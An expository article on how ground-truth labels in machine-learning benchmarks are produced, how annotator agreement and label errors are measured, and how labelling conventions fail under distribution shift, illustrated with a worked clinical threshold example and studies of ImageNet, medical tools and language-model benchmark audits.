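# Ground-Truth Labels in Machine-Learning Benchmarks: Their Social Origins and Their Failure Under Distribution Shift

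## What a ground-truth label is, and the kinds of distribution shift

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. The answer for a single example is its label, such as "toxic" for an online comment, "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "bone age 120 months" for an X-ray of a child's hand. Somebody or something supplied each label in a particular place and year, following a rule about what counts as what, called the labelling convention. The convention can be a threshold, a list of categories, or sometimes just a habit. A model trained on the labels learns the convention too, and people may then use the model on patients, comments or fields that the convention doesn't fit.

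### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed data set with labels and a score, which researchers use to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts: a learning problem that defines what to predict, a data set split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images identified correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

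The custom goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for a good many grand promises about artificial intelligence and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect inputs x (images, comments, blood readings) and attach a label y to each.
2. Split the examples into sets that don't overlap: a training set, a validation set for checking progress along the way, and a test set that stays out of reach until the end.
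3. Train the model f by any method at all.
4. Run f on the test inputs, compare each output with the label, and average.

As a formula, the test error over n examples is

(1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where ℓ measures the mismatch between output and label. If ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, accuracy is one minus this number. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the whole thing "one simple trick".

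*An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) rules out adding to or cleaning up the data set later unless the benchmark specifies it, so that every model is tested against the same target. This makes scores comparable across years, but it also preserves the labelling convention in use when the data set was made.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are sufficient for a test score to estimate how the model will do on new cases. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. None of these conditions requires the labels to be right, so the score estimates performance on new cases with labels of the same kind.

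### Where the term comes from

"Ground truth" came into science from aerial reconnaissance. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the term through dictionaries and archives. A poem of 1833 uses the phrase loosely, to mean a basic truth. The technical sense appears in CIA documents from January and February 1964, where it meant finding out what was on the surface beneath an airborne sensor. The earliest civilian example in the Oxford English Dictionary is a remote-sensing paper from a 1964 symposium, printed in 1965.

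NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) describes how ground truth was collected at a test site in Texas. Ground parties measured crops and soil while an aircraft passed overhead, keeping in touch with it by radio. They also took temperatures on the ground to calibrate the aircraft's infrared images.

Ground truth was at first a second measurement of the same field, taken from closer up. Woodhouse thinks the word "truth" was too strong even for that. He prefers a phrase from measurement theory, "accepted reference value", which in practice means a value from a method that people trust more than the one they are checking. The term spread anyway, and he counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles that used it and another 27,348 in other disciplines, mostly computer science and engineering. Many tasks in those disciplines don't allow a closer measurement. For example, the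 only way to check whether a comment is toxic is to ask more people.

### Who supplies the labels

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go through the usual places where labels come from. With reference tables added, the list looks like this:

- Instruments, such as thermometers, satellites and laboratory tests. Someone still has to choose the sensor, where to put it and how often to read it.
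- Experts, such as radiologists who mark tumours. One much-used data set on mushrooms took its labels from a field guide and put the species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. Later users can't tell which ones those were.
- Crowds of paid or volunteer annotators. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, a very widely used benchmark for image recognition.
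- Existing records, such as hospital bills or arrests, which someone kept for another purpose.
- Reference tables. A reference standard is an agreed scale, atlas or table of normal values for judging cases, like the atlas of hand X-rays from which a radiologist reads off a bone age.

Developers also make synthetic data, for instance by inserting artificial nodules into real lung scans. They know the correct label for each inserted nodule because they put it there.

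### The target and the recorded label

The target is what the user wants to know, but the data set often records a stand-in for it. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the target and Y for the stand-in. For example, a patient's medical need is a Y*, and the cost of their care, which the hospital has on file, is the Y. Similarly, reoffending is a Y* and re-arrest is the Y.

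A large data set averages away much of the random error in recorded labels, but not systematic error. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, a model could predict re-arrest well and still be wrong about who reoffends. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) makes the general point that when the error in the recorded label is not random, good performance on that label doesn't guarantee accuracy on the true one.

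Two labels for the same image can also describe different things. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of close-up images of skin lesions. A biopsy result describes the tissue, while the label "suspicious" records a dermatologist's judgement of the image and would change if someone edited the image before the dermatologist saw it. They make a similar point about brain scans on which radiologists have outlined tumours by hand. A model trained on these outlines learns to replicate the manual process rather than the underlying anatomy.

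### Votes and agreement

When annotators disagree about an item's label, the usual fix is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. The gain depends on that independence. Annotators who learned the same unsuitable rule will make the same mistake, and a vote can't remove it. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of annotation in computer vision, found that agreement scores rise with the first few raters and level off at around six to eight. The scores drop when raters split into groups of similar size that follow different conventions.

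To check consistency, researchers report inter-rater agreement, usually with a correction for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which high raw agreement yields only a moderate kappa. Two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, and each marks 90% of the items PASS. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

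Low agreement often reflects differences in annotators' thresholds for applying a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from 0.62 to 0.39 after a new annotator joined. The new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The sample was small, but *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated part, reports a similar result. Chance-corrected agreement on one task with one set of guidelines ranged from 0.218 to 0.753, depending mainly on who the annotators were.

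Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn in *Multi-Label Agreement* that high agreement doesn't by itself prove the labels valid. It shows that the annotators applied a rule in the same way, but the rule could still be a bad one for the purpose.

### Three kinds of shift

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is the probability of label y given input x. Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The definitions below are the usual ones, as in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020).

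Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients, but a given scan still calls for the same diagnosis. The standard correction gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs.

Label shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer or more common while its signs stay the same. This also changes P(y|x). Suppose a sign appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, a patient with the sign has a 90% chance of being sick. If only a tenth are sick, the chance is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. Someone who knows the new prevalence can correct for this with Bayes' rule. Without a correction, the model's probabilities are off, and its accuracy can also change considerably, as *Deployment of Image Analysis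 Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) that comes from the relation between input and label, not merely from prevalence, so the same input now has a different correct label. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) call it the most severe form of shift because the function the model learned is no longer right. They list new diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions as example causes.

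Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that most real shifts change the inputs, the labels and the relation between them all at once. The kinds of shift are also hard to distinguish by looking at a model's outputs. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in how the images look can affect the outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

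Concept shift can arise because the world differs, as when the same blood reading carries more risk in one population than in another, or because the labelling convention differs, as when two clinics give the same state of the body different names. Castro and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They use "manifestation shift" for cases where a disease shows itself differently in the body, and "annotation shift" for cases where the same image would tend to get a different label, perhaps because two health centres use slightly different grading scales. They equate only annotation shift with concept shift, but a change in how a disease looks will normally change P(y|x) as well. They see no general correction for either kind of shift without strong assumptions. For annotation shift, someone may have to relabel the data.

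### A worked example

Suppose doctors in setting A call a blood reading above 7.0 high-risk, and the rule works well for people there. In setting B, harm begins at 6.0. A developer trains a model on A's labels, and the model learns A's rule perfectly. A clinic in B then uses the model on 1,000 people.

| Reading | People in B | Model's output | Label by A's rule | Label by B's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
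| Above 7.0 | 100 | high-risk | high-risk | high-risk |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 150 | low-risk | low-risk | high-risk |
| Below 6.0 | 750 | low-risk | low-risk | low-risk |

By B's standard, the model is right about 850 of the 1,000 people: the 100 it flags and 750 of those it doesn't. Its accuracy is therefore 85%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 75%. Its sensitivity, the share of high-risk people it flags, is 100 out of 250, or 40%. It raises no false alarms, so a doctor who followed up only the flagged patients would find none of its errors.

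Suppose the developer tests the model in B before the clinic adopts it. She collects readings from the same 1,000 people and labels them by the published rule, which is A's. The model scores 100%. All three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions can hold, and a sample of a million would give the same result. Two annotators who both apply A's rule would agree on every case, for a kappa of 1. The kappa between A's labels and B's is only (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, but nobody can calculate that without B's labels. Retraining on B's readings with A's labels gives the same model, and so does reweighting.

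Information from outside A's rule would expose the failure, most obviously a record of which of the 150 people in the middle group later came to harm. Someone has to collect such records. As Castro and colleagues note, the data a model receives after deployment come without ground-truth labels, which makes its performance there difficult or impossible to assess.

So far the example has assumed that bodies differ between A and B. The scores would also be 85% and 40% if bodies in A and B were alike but B's doctors preferred to treat earlier, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone. In the second case, the 150 people would reflect a disagreement over policy, and it wouldn't be obvious that the model should change. In practice, risk usually rises gradually with no sharp starting point, so any cut-off depends partly on facts about bodies and partly on a decision about how much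 risk to accept.

### Four views of the problem

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem this is. One view is that labels approximate facts and that people can find and correct the errors in them. Correcting them is worthwhile because errors in the ground data bias the accuracy estimate, as Foody (2024) showed with remote-sensing simulations in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*. Högberg and colleagues think that every ground truth is a human construction, reliable only in a context like the one that produced it. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from psychological testing and treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, so anyone who draws a larger conclusion from a score has to state the assumptions behind that conclusion and give evidence for them. WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, treats the problem as a shift in the data that researchers can measure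 and train models to withstand.

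## First view: labels approximate facts, and their errors can be corrected

On the first view, a label records a fact that existed before the labeling. Whoever wrote a digit meant a 4 or a 9, and a lump is either malignant or it isn't. If two radiologists disagree, one of them is wrong, and a biopsy will usually show which. More careful annotators, a third opinion or a closer measurement should make the labels more accurate.

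Many label errors fit this description well. One question in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, states that you had 14 bags of cookies and ends by asking how many bags you had. The recorded answer is 2, which can be corrected without a theory of social context.

### Finding the errors automatically

Checking every label by hand costs too much for large data sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning to pick out the suspicious ones first. It works roughly like this:

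1. Get a model's class probabilities for each test example, making sure that the model never trained on that example.
2. From these, estimate how often examples of each true class carry each recorded label. The share that carry the wrong one, ρ, is the estimated error rate. This step assumes that mistakes depend only on the true class (people mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players).
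3. For each example, subtract the highest probability given to any other class from the probability of the recorded label. Flag the ρ × n examples with the lowest results.
4. Show the flagged examples to people. Here, five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each one. It counted as an error if fewer than three of them backed the recorded label.

| Test set | Content | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
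|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
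| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts who reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images found something wrong with 16% of them, which puts ImageNet's error rate closer to 20%.

"Error" is a broad term here, though. The workers agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. On IMDB, where the label is either positive or negative, 552 of the 725 errors were reviews with no majority either way. More than half of the errors that the experts found among unflagged images were pictures that fit two labels, so fixing them would mean dropping the rule that each image gets one label.

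Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but on the 1,428 correctable images alone, it nearly reversed the order. NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, so some of a large model's lead on the original labels could come from repeating those mistakes. Part of the reversal may be an artefact, because ResNet-50's predictions were used to flag the images, which probably favours closely related models.

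### Cleaned benchmarks for language models

Label errors matter more as models improve. If a model is right 70% of the time, a few wrong labels account for only a small share of its apparent mistakes, but at 95% they can account for most of them.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks regarded as more or less solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. Out of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to 3. For GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, the numbers were 26 and 1. The cleaning also exposed real model failures that the benchmark errors had hidden. For example, when a question asked for the second of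 two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

Later audits of harder benchmarks have found much higher error rates:

- *OptiMind* (2025) reports errors in 50% of the test problems in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH, two benchmarks on mathematical optimisation. Cleaning took experts a month.
- *SALUS* (2026) found 68 faulty tasks in a random sample of 200 from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. The maintainers' own update left 47 of the 68 unchanged.
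- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many subjects.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions of the same exam. They passed 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version.

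*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by physicists of six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to struggle. On three sets drawn from public sources, the auditors blamed the model for only 4 of 152 apparent errors. Some of the rest were grading failures. For example, PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, an equivalent expression. After the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first of three models on PHYBench.

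On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the 116 that remained. That is about 95 right answers before and 91 after, so the gain came from the smaller number of questions. The auditors had also reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, which biased the exclusions in its favour. CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is a cleaner test of the view because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions. They repaired 29 of those, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

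Models are useful for finding errors but less reliable at fixing them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote flawed questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions.

It's less clear how much correction helps when the labels are for training. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition, found that retraining on cleaned data often added almost nothing, even where errors in the test set had distorted the scores. But in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used leading language models to relabel a standard training corpus for choosing a word's dictionary sense. Three older systems, retrained on the new labels with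 no other change, gained several points on test sets that hadn't been relabelled.

### One noisy label on many items

If the aim is only to find out which model is better, perfect labels may be a waste of money. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that a fixed labeling budget is best spent on one label for each of many items rather than several labels for each of fewer items.

Suppose one classifier's accuracy is higher than another's by ε, and each annotator is right with probability q. Then the better classifier's expected lead per test item is (2q − 1)ε, or 0.6ε when q = 0.8. A majority vote of three raises label accuracy to 89.6%, as calculated earlier, and the lead to 0.792ε, which is 1.32 times as large. But the same money would pay for single labels on three times as many items, which increases the lead relative to random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.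 In general, three votes multiply the lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5, so the extra items help more.

This comparison uses rough bounds. The full proof relies on Cramér's theorem, a result about the probability of rare events, and covers only large budgets. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and the single label consistently performed better.

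An earlier experiment inspired the theorem, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt's group built ImageNot, a data set with as many images and classes as ImageNet but with labels from a noisy web crawl. Popular image models ranked in exactly the same order on both data sets.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The task is a yes/no classification, and the goal is to rank classifiers, not to learn their exact accuracy.
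- Unlabelled items cost next to nothing.
- Items and annotators are independent random draws.
- On every item, a randomly chosen annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Label errors don't favour the worse classifier. More precisely, labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. (There's also a technical condition on how unevenly the errors are spread.)

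Dorner and Hardt take the correct label to be the one that most of the whole annotator pool would choose, so a mistake shared by most of the pool counts as correct. If correctness instead depends on a fact outside the pool, the last two assumptions can both fail.

In the clinic from setting B, harm begins at a reading of 6.0, but the published threshold is 7.0. One classifier uses 7.0 and the other uses 6.0, so the second is better. They disagree about 150 of the 1,000 people. If all the annotators learned the 7.0 rule, they mislabel all 150, so q = 0 there and the better classifier's expected lead is (0 − 1) × 0.15 = −0.15. A bigger test set only makes the worse classifier more certain to win. Voting makes the labels worse when most annotators, but not all, share the mistake. If 40% of the annotators knew the right threshold, a majority of three would be right about these people only 35.2%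 of the time.

How often real labels violate the assumptions has to be measured. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors in their test sets were mostly systematic, which counts against the assumptions, but the overall ImageNet ranking held after the labels were corrected. Dorner and Hardt advise benchmark designers to first collect several labels for each item in a small sample, then adjust the instructions and the choice of annotators until the labels are "truly noisy rather than biased". That should work where annotators disagree, but not in the clinic example, where they all agree.

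### Do the same labels come back?

If labels approximate facts, a second group of annotators should mostly reproduce them. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022) tested this in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, using nine of the ten sets of flagged examples from the confident-learning study. Five new Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each recorded label was right, and the researchers compared the new majority votes with the old ones. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

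For the three text sets (20news, Amazon and IMDB), alpha was between 0.071 and 0.075, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On IMDB, the two majorities agreed on 59.0% of reviews, compared with 55.9% expected by chance alone. Alpha was higher for the image sets, at 0.384 to 0.582, but still below 0.6, a common minimum.

The result undermines the estimate that 2.90% of IMDB's labels are wrong, because that figure depends on votes that another five workers wouldn't reproduce. It doesn't mean that IMDB's labels in general are random, because the workers judged only the hardest examples. The replication also wasn't exact, since the new workers saw no sample images of each class. On ImageNet, they agreed with one another much less than the original workers had.

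Wong and colleagues then hired workers with better track records for a pilot on 100 items per set. Alpha rose in all nine sets and passed 0.6 in four. It rose from 0.074 to 0.644 for Amazon but only from 0.435 to 0.444 for ImageNet. On the first view, we should expect this kind of improvement, at least for some tasks. But better raters could also agree more because they apply the same rule more consistently, and we can't tell from alpha whether that happened or their labels were closer to the truth.

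### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection and labeling procedure with new images. They drew candidates from the photo site Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers select those that showed the right object. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

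Years of tuning models to the old test images don't explain the drop in accuracy. If they did, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking stayed almost the same. Wrong labels don't explain the drop either, since the researchers had reviewed the new images by hand and removed the incorrect ones.

What did matter was how readily workers recognised the images. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who pick an image as an example of its class its selection frequency. They built three test sets from the same candidates:

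- When they matched selection frequencies to those of the original images, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points.
- When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, it fell by 3.2 points.
- When they took the most-selected images in each class, it rose by 2.1 points.

They concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models, probably because of small differences in the human annotation step.

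In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attribute most of the drop to the matching itself. In their analogy, if you flip a pile of fair coins ten times each and keep those that land heads every time, the ones you keep look two-headed but are still fair. Likewise, with only about ten workers per image, some hard Flickr images got high selection frequencies by luck and passed as easy ones. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

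On either account, accuracy depends heavily on how clear an image must be to get into the test set. All three rebuilt sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them, so correcting labels wouldn't remove the difference.

### Conventions that every annotator follows

Cleaning works best on questions where a person or model has given an answer that differs from the recorded one. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses ambiguous questions when every model's answer matches the key. The audit of Arabic benchmarks in *Jais 3* (2026) has the same gap, because it covered only items that at least one strong model got wrong.

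Sometimes the problem is the list of possible labels. Philippov and colleagues also cleaned a word-sense test set by having three professional lexicographers review 363 suspicious items. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, 29 of them because all three lexicographers chose differently. The senses came from WordNet, a lexical database with distinctions so fine that it has separate senses of "however" for concession and contrast. When the researchers merged similar senses, the experts agreed more and the models scored higher. Better annotators wouldn't have achieved this, since the experts were disagreeing over distinctions built into WordNet.

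Zhai and colleagues put questions that rest on subjective conventions into their undecided set, which is sensible for a benchmark that needs firm answers. But they could do this only because they recognised that those conventions were open to dispute, and in the clinic example nobody would recognise this. The predictions of a model trained on the 7.0 rule match the recorded labels for the 150 people in the middle group, so confident learning would not flag those labels.

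## Second view: every ground truth belongs to the setting that made it

In the clinic example, "low-risk" is the wrong label for a reading of 6.5 in setting B and the right one in setting A. Anyone who wants to correct the labels has to decide first which setting they are for. Högberg and colleagues think the same goes for labels in general. They use "ground truth" as a countable noun, because any task has many possible ground truths and a developer builds one of them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

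1. People build a ground truth by choosing a problem, a source of examples, instruments, a list of categories and annotators.
2. These choices could have gone another way, and the result would then have been a different ground truth.
3. A model learns from the labels that came out, and its accuracy is the share of them that it matches.
4. So the accuracy figure holds only for settings where the same choices make sense.

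They call this "situated reliability". The idea is to specify where, when and for what a model is reliable, instead of calling it reliable in general. It isn't a quantity that anyone could calculate. They consider ground truths necessary and don't want developers to give them up. They expect a ground truth made for one context to be sharper there but usable in fewer places.

### Building a ground truth in the laboratory

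Much of this view comes from researchers who watched people build and use data sets. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) follows three computer scientists at a European laboratory working on saliency detection, the task of finding the parts of a picture that attract a viewer's attention. People notice different things, so for years there was no agreed set of right answers for ordinary photographs.

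In 2007, Liu and colleagues got round this by changing the problem. Their algorithm would look for the single object that stood out most, and they built a ground truth to match:

1. They collected 130,099 images from the web and kept 20,840 that, in their judgement, contained only one salient object.
2. Three workers drew a rectangle around the object in each image. Liu and colleagues kept the images where the rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000.
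3. Nine more workers drew rectangles on 5,000 of these, and the average of the nine became the right answer.

Agreement was high partly because the pictures that people disagreed about had already been removed. Liu and colleagues put the data set online, and other researchers adopted its definition of the problem along with its images. By 2013, researchers were competing to build algorithms that found one or two objects in simple pictures quickly and accurately.

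The three researchers wanted their algorithm to find several objects per picture, including faces, and rank them by importance. No existing ground truth had such labels, so they made one from 800 photographs, 632 of them with faces. Thirty paid online workers drew rectangles, and the researchers traced the exact outlines by hand. Their algorithm beat every published algorithm they compared it with on this ground truth.

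Conference reviewers rejected the paper in June 2014, mainly because the researchers had tested the algorithm only on their own ground truth. According to Jaton, the algorithm would have scored below competing algorithms on the older ground truths, which contained hardly any faces and measured something else. A year later, the researchers submitted the same algorithm and ground truth to a smaller conference, this time presenting the ground truth as the main contribution, and won the award for best short paper.

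Jaton concludes that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths", and that we can't rank algorithms built for different targets against each other. That seems a bit too strong. The reviewers had a reasonable worry, because it's easy to win on a test you made yourself. With results on the old data sets, readers could at least have seen how much worse the new algorithm did on the old task.

With saliency, people can at least point to what caught their eye. Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, examines a harder case, a system that analyses a job applicant's voice to predict "employee fit". Before anyone can train such a system, someone has to turn fit into a recorded answer. Kang traces each step of that translation, asks what it assumes, and concludes that the system isn't a feasible use of machine learning. Correcting the labels seems unlikely to help, since there may be no fact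 about fit for them to approximate.

### Five tools at one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers evaluated five diagnostic tools. The tools had high published scores, mostly AUCs, which summarize error rates on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The managers then asked their own experts to label local cases and compared the tools' outputs with those labels.

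| Tool | Published score | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
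| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two radiologists in consensus |

None of the five met expectations. The brain tumour tool, for example, took in half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

When the tools moved to a new hospital, the labels changed along with the patients, so the change in patients may not be the only reason for the lower scores. For mammograms, the labels probably got worse, because a biopsy is better evidence of cancer than one radiologist's reading. One manager found many mammograms that the model had misread and many that the radiologist had. The pilots are therefore good evidence that a tool may fall short of its published score when tested against another set of expert labels, but weaker evidence that the tools were worse at finding disease in the new hospital.

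Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what from know-how. A label records what an expert concluded but not how she got there, perhaps by comparing earlier scans or considering the patient's history. The managers discovered that the radiologists who read mammograms for the tool's developers hadn't looked at earlier images, which would ordinarily count as malpractice. The radiologists had skipped this step to keep the comparison with the model fair.

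Three of the tools went forward anyway. For bone age and brain tumours, the managers thought the existing methods were so uncertain that a flawed tool might still help. The chest tool would only sort the queue, and radiologists would still make the diagnosis, so the managers could accept false alarms. For this pilot they had also moved one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue even though the X-rays were the same.

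### Where the setting gets in

A setting can affect a label before an annotator sees the example. Högberg and colleagues' cases include a catalogue of new craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as "fresh" only if they had one image of the ground without it and a later image with it. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because nobody had taken the earlier image.

The list of categories matters too. Researchers trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Merging classes makes a test easier because confusing two types in the same merged class no longer counts as a mistake, so the higher score doesn't mean that the second model understood Mars better. For the first model's outputs to score 92% on the broader classes, 18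 of its 26 percentage points of error would have to be confusions of this kind. Högberg and colleagues say that neither ground truth is right without a use in mind. For example, if one of the 5 classes mixed firm ground with sand that could trap a rover, the second model's 92% accuracy would be little help in choosing a landing site.

Experts' labels reflect their own purposes. Labeling mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous" makes sense for someone deciding what to eat, and a model that learns this rule will give cautious advice. For a chemist looking for toxins, the same labels contain an unknown number of false positives. Högberg and colleagues don't know how many papers would have reached different conclusions if they had used all three original classes.

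ImageNet combined several such choices. Its categories came from WordNet, the lexical database with the two senses of "however". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, aimed to find 500 to 1,000 images for most of WordNet's 80,000 concepts. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, reconstructed how the work went:

1. The team fed the words for each concept into web search engines and collected tens of thousands of candidate images. By the team's own estimate, only about 10% of the search results were accurate.
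2. They first hired undergraduates to check the images, but one of them calculated that this would take 19 years.
3. They considered letting an algorithm do part of the sorting, and dropped the idea because the labels would then be only as good as the algorithm.
4. They turned to Mechanical Turk, where about 49,000 workers in 167 countries confirmed or denied that an image showed the concept. A majority settled disagreements, and images without enough agreement stayed out.

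The team didn't publish what the workers earned or which countries most of them came from. Denton and colleagues think these details seemed unimportant because the design rested on the assumption that everyone sees the same thing in a picture, which would make workers interchangeable. They argue that the result reflects a particular way of seeing, shaped by what people photographed and posted in the late 2000s. For instance, trout tend to appear as fishing trophies and lobsters as food.

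### Annotation across rich and poor countries

Psychologists have a similar worry about their own experiments. Most used participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and psychologists often generalised the results to everyone. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to data annotation. The people who commission labels and write the instructions mostly live in WEIRD countries, but most annotators, unlike the psychologists' participants, live in poorer ones. The photographs and comments they label often come from WEIRD countries too, so annotators may be judging people from societies they know only at a distance.

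Smart and colleagues describe two pressures on annotators. Instructions often use official categories, such as the race and gender boxes on a census form, and annotators have little chance to object to them. Annotators also need the work, so they try to guess what the client wants. If these pressures are strong, labels from 167 countries could still reflect one country's categories. If they are weak, models built for people elsewhere will reflect the annotators' own habits of judgement, which Smart and colleagues call a possible "inverse WEIRD" effect.

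The two effects oppose each other, and the paper is theoretical and measures neither. Its clearest practical consequence is that you can infer little from the annotators' nationalities about whose convention the labels follow. You would also need to see the instructions.
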